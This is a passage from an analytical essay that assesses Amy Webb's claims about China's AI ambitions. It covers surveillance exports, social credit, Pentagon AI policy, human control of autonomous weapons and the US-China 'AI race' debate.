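Webb expects China to pass its methods on to its Belt and Road partners. A government can buy Chinese cameras, copy Chinese internet laws or let its data reach China, and it can do any of these without the others. The evidence is strongest for equipment sales.

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies, including IBM, Palantir and Cisco, supplied 32. Sheena Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing platforms since 2008. These counts show how widely the technology has spread, but a country with one trial in one city can count as much as a country with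 cameras everywhere.

Feldstein's figures give little support to the idea that Belt and Road membership drives adoption. He found AI surveillance in 36 of 86 member countries, or 42%, almost the same as the 43% for all countries in his index. Members are poorer on average, though, and fewer of them might have adopted it without Chinese loans. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos and Uganda among the countries where cheap loans probably mattered. But he also found the technology in 51% of advanced democracies, a higher share than in closed autocracies.

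Beraja and colleagues found a clearer political pattern in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Their data included 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. The timing suggests that buyers often act on their own fears. Greitens also emphasises demand, noting that mayors and police chiefs want help with crime and Chinese companies offer complete systems at prices they can afford. Chinese companies can still make a government much better at watching its opponents, even if it already wanted to do so and needed no persuasion from Beijing.

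### Copied laws, data and the export of social credit

Webb's own examples mostly concern laws. Her best one is Tanzania, which she reports received Chinese technical assistance and adopted many of China's data and internet policies. She quotes a senior official who praised "our Chinese friends" for blocking foreign media and replacing them with homegrown sites. This shows contact and admiration, but not that Tanzania's leaders, who had their own reasons to restrict critics, would have acted differently without China.

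Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law resembles China's, and both require some companies to store data locally. But Vietnam is a one-party state that has long distrusted Beijing, and its largest mobile operator avoided Huawei when it built its 5G network. Vietnam could copy a useful law without becoming dependent on Chinese technology. India fits Webb's argument worst. It never joined the Belt and Road Initiative, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and its 2023 data protection law dropped an earlier draft's general requirement to keep copies of personal data in the country.

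There is less public evidence that exported equipment gives Beijing access to foreign data. In the best-known allegation, *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this, and the *Journal* found no evidence that the employees were spying for Beijing. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so the risk is real, but neither report shows that China routinely collects data through the systems its companies sell.

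Webb raises the export of social credit itself only as a question. The closest case is Venezuela's "fatherland card", which the Chinese company ZTE helped to build. Reuters reported in 2018 that the card's database recorded people's benefits and party membership, and whether they had voted. The card gave the government a way to reward loyalty, though it did not score citizens. China's General Offices do call for cooperation with Belt and Road countries, but on commercial credit services and the mutual recognition of credit reports.

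MERICS reports that foreign companies registered in China are subject to the social credit system on the same terms as Chinese ones. Beijing can therefore use the system's records to pressure them inside China. This is much more limited than the system Webb imagines, in which scores would govern business between other countries.

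## Webb's warnings and the American debate over AI rivalry with China

President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019, and the Pentagon published an AI strategy the next day. Within a week, *WIRED* ran an excerpt from Webb's forthcoming book in which she argued that neither step would solve Washington's "recruitment problem". She wrote that the government could not offer enough to draw AI experts away from well-paid jobs in industry, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's forthcoming book, "The Big Nine"* (2019).

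The Pentagon knew about the problem. In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was training software to recognise objects in drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) described the new strategy's passages on ethics, safety and transparency as well suited to making tech workers less wary. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought much of the expertise it could not hire, awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Those contracts ease the shortage Webb described, but the government still needs its own experts to judge what it is buying.

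### Code, combat and the "pacing threat"

Webb also thought the Pentagon had the wrong idea of war. She writes that her view of future wars as contests of code took "a long time to find widespread alignment" in her meetings there. She bases this view partly on her claim that China has fought no war since 1979, seems to have no serious military adversaries and "hasn't made enemies of other nations", so its military build-up must have some other purpose. She leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing has threatened to take by force, the United States, which might defend it, and India, which disputes its border with China. Those conflicts are enough to explain why China wants stronger conventional forces. It is also hard to treat code and combat as alternatives when software helps to guide drones and find targets in Ukraine, but the two armies still fight over ground and destroy cities.

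On 26 June 2019 Webb presented her case to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts on problems facing military commanders. In her slides, Strategic Multilayer Assessment's *Defending Global Interests* (2019), she calls China a "militaristic, diplomatic and economic pacing threat", meaning the rival whose progress sets the standard a military has to meet. She also lists the "early success" of the social credit score among China's strengths, so her mistaken account of that system reached a Pentagon audience.

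Three weeks later she told *Politico* that China was outspending, out-researching, outpacing and out-staffing the United States. She added that Americans "are continuing to fail" to see China as a pacing threat in AI, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb discusses the US and China's geopolitical rivalry over AI* (2019). This was an exaggeration, at least about the Pentagon, which had made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority in January 2018.

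The claim about spending is also doubtful. The same *Politico* article quoted Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, as saying that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI. But Tianjin had announced an investment fund of that size, which is different from spending the money. Later in 2019, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, estimated that China's total public spending on AI research in 2018 was a few billion dollars, roughly comparable to what the US government was spending.

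### Human control of weapons

Webb gives a "chilling example" of the military danger. She writes that American policy is to keep a human in the loop however advanced the machines become, and adds, "That is not the case in China." Keeping a human in the loop usually means that a person approves each attack, but the Pentagon has no general rule requiring this. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive does not ban such weapons, though senior officials must review many of them before the Pentagon develops or fields them.

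Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the original policy. Some American analysts want to make full use of what it permits. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because jamming could cut the weapons off from human operators. In August 2023 the Pentagon began the Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in battle.

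Webb's evidence about China is a remark by Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, head of the Chinese military's science and technology commission, that China must "seize the opportunity to change paradigms". The remark mentions neither autonomous weapons nor human control. In April 2018, eleven months before Webb's book came out, Chinese diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover only those nobody could stop after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China was giving up very little.

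Kania (2020) reported in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that China was investing heavily in robotics and drone swarms, though she found it difficult to evaluate how sophisticated these weapons were. The American and Chinese governments have therefore both endorsed human control in principle while keeping their freedom to build weapons that need little of it.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, six months after an earlier meeting in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If Bessent's account is right, China now accepts, at least verbally, the principle that Webb said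 it lacked. Without a written text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that a human must approve each attack or only order the mission.

### Webb's remedies

Webb does not want the United States to copy China's system. In her slides, she recommends moving federal money into basic research and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress closed it in 1995. She also proposes friendlier relations between the Pentagon and technology companies, and courses in AI, game theory and economics in a new version of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become military officers.

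Her most ambitious proposal is the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, which sets common rules for AI in her optimistic scenario. She prefers it to national regulation. In a March 2019 op-ed, she argued that AI was changing so fast that any rules written that year would be out of date before they took effect, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb underscores the importance of collaboration* (2019). This is a good argument against rules that name particular techniques, but a much weaker one against rules about outcomes, such as liability for harm or a duty to test products before selling them. It also counts against the alliance, since dozens of governments would probably need longer to negotiate one than a single legislature would need to pass a law. Her slides name economic sanctions as "drivers" of the alliance, and governments could hardly impose sanctions without first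 agreeing on rules specific enough for violations to be identified.

The US government has acted on parts of this list, though Webb was not the only person asking for these measures. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases in research funding, but Congress then provided much less than the act allowed. The House voted in 2019 for $6 million to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final bill negotiated with the Senate did not include the money. The Global Partnership on AI came closest to Webb's alliance. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and fifteen members, including the United States, launched it in June 2020. China did not join, and the partnership had no power to impose sanctions.

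### Who shaped American policy

Webb may have reinforced American concern about Chinese AI, but she did not start it, since policy was already taking shape when she began writing about the subject for a wide audience. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, a month before the issue of *Inc.* that carried her op-ed. Trump's executive order and the Pentagon's strategy came three weeks before her book.

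The Commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented the Commission's recommendations to two House subcommittees that month. The commissioners wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

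Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history by a publication that covers AI policy, traces how these ideas entered government. Jason Matheny had worked at the Commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan came from the same circle of researchers around CSET. All three were among the officials behind the October 2022 controls that cut China off from the most advanced chips. Under Trump, the 2025 AI Action Plan kept the goal of beating China but pursued it by removing regulation and selling American technology as widely as possible.

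No comparable record links Webb to a policy. Transformer names technology companies, defence contractors, commissions and think tanks as the sources of the race narrative, which holds that the two countries are in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them will win. It does not mention Webb. This omission is only weak evidence against her influence, because the article is mainly about lobbying, and private briefings leave few public records. Her Pentagon slides are stronger evidence, because their recommendations do not include the chip controls, the most forceful step the United States has taken against Chinese AI.

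Webb clearly had access to government. Besides the Pentagon briefing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made her one of the first nine fellows of its foresight centre. But GAO's *Deep Space & Deep Fakes* (2019) describes a centre for foresight in general, and the centre's opening conference dealt with space policy and faked media. Her Milken Institute speaker biography calls her a trusted adviser to three White House administrations, but does not specify what she advised them about or whether they took the advice.

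Webb reached some of the same conclusions as the Commission and the Pentagon, but that does not show she influenced them. She proposed a new officer training programme for AI in 2019, and two years later the Commission proposed a digital service academy and a civilian reserve of technologists. Both were responding to a staff shortage that the Pentagon had been discussing since before the Google protests. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called China the Pentagon's "pacing challenge" in 2021, but that phrase was already established military jargon when Webb used a version of it.

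Webb's clearest contribution was a vocabulary for general readers. A March 2019 New America essay on the US-China rivalry uses her phrase "the big nine" for the companies leading AI research and quotes her claim that China wants a new world order. But the essay reaches a quite different conclusion from hers. It predicts a popular rebellion against control by machines and expects the United States to lead it, provided that American companies bring in a wider range of people.

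### Whether there is a race

Webb's remarks to *Politico* drew an angry response within days. The Intercept (2019) quoted them as an example of alarm without substance, and asked what the United States would gain by beating China at a technology Beijing was using for surveillance and repression. Its writer concluded, "Second place sounds more than fine." He also pointed out that Facebook and Google were citing Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate them, and argued that speed was the real danger.

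The criticism is fair to what Webb told *Politico*, where she complained of being outspent and outpaced without explaining what the money was for. It is less fair to her book, in which she faults all nine companies for putting speed before safety. But her position suited the American companies in some ways. She opposed regulation, and her slides for the Pentagon warned that breaking up big technology companies "could cause critical security problems downstream". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had similarly warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

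Later critics have focused on the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's history, calls a race for decisive advantage over other countries a "dangerous fiction". The history gives two main reasons to doubt that Beijing is running such a race. China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power in one project. The critics also fear that talk of a race could start one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

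In "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racial fears of China. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, also expressed scepticism in an essay called "The Myth of the AI Race".

Those who believe in the rivalry can accept much of this. "The Great Tech Rivalry" (2021), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and others, described China as a serious competitor in AI, chips, 5G, quantum computing, biotechnology and green energy. Its argument doesn't depend on a race to AGI, because a country can gain economic and military power from ordinary AI, for example by putting better software into its missiles and drones. China's 2017 development plan is good evidence that Beijing is competing.

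Members of Congress often claim more than this evidence supports. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, opened a June 2025 hearing by asking whether "free nations" or "authoritarian regimes" would lead AI, and called the contest the space race of the century, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) transcript. But AI has no agreed finish line comparable to the Moon landing, and one country can lead in the best models while the other leads in putting AI to use.

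Some specialists have long held both views. Six weeks after *Politico* quoted Kania on American underspending, she and Helen Toner of CSET questioned the arms-race label in CNAS's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* (2019), while also discussing Chinese military AI and human rights abuses. The evidence better supports the view that the rivalry is real but has no known point at which one side wins permanently. Webb's economic and military warnings depend only on the rivalry, but her catastrophic scenario also assumes a race that one side can win, because it requires China to build a superintelligence first.

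### Webb on China in 2026

Webb returned to the subject on 17 May 2026, just after Trump had visited Xi in Beijing with a group of American chief executives. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1084 Transcript* (2026), she repeats her complaint that the United States has no national strategy. American companies plan to invest about $800 billion in data centres, by her estimate, and Washington has left the use of those centres to the market. She complained in 2019 that China was outspending the United States, but she now objects to how Americans spend their money.

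Webb says China "has a history of announcing plans and not making good on them", but has kept to them in the past couple of cycles. She thus partly agrees with critics who had warned against reading the 2017 development plan as a forecast. She also says China is "not going to be the one innovating and creating brand new stuff". She expects it to "fast follow", which means copying and improving on other countries' advances soon after they appear, and to benefit by giving nearly everyone cheap access to AI. In 2018, she expected China to become AI's undisputed global leader.

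Her new view is close to that of some American hawks. A month earlier, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, told Congress that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceeded its abilities (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Mahmood presented fast following as a threat that involves theft, whereas Webb calls it "really smart" when a country combines it with long-term planning.

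Webb has changed her mind most about competition inside China. In her book she wrote that Xi rejects market economies and that China's "tightly controlled domestic economy walls itself off from competition". In the broadcast she praises China and Japan as more open and competitive than the United States, citing China's roughly 100 electric car makers. She says American AI should have a hundred serious companies in every part of the industry but has "a couple of dominant players". In her book she missed how hard Chinese companies compete with one another, but she now risks overlooking the state's power to stop any of them, as it stopped Ant's stock market listing in 2020.

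Webb still opposes regulating AI and still sees political continuity as an advantage for China, though she does not think it is "great to have a dictator, benevolent or not". She recommends studying China's practical attitude to AI, which she contrasts with an American discussion that alternates between utopia and robots that "murder me in my sleep". She also raises the possibility that Xi will see an opportunity to take Taiwan by force. Her 2019 account of China's military left out this kind of war over territory.
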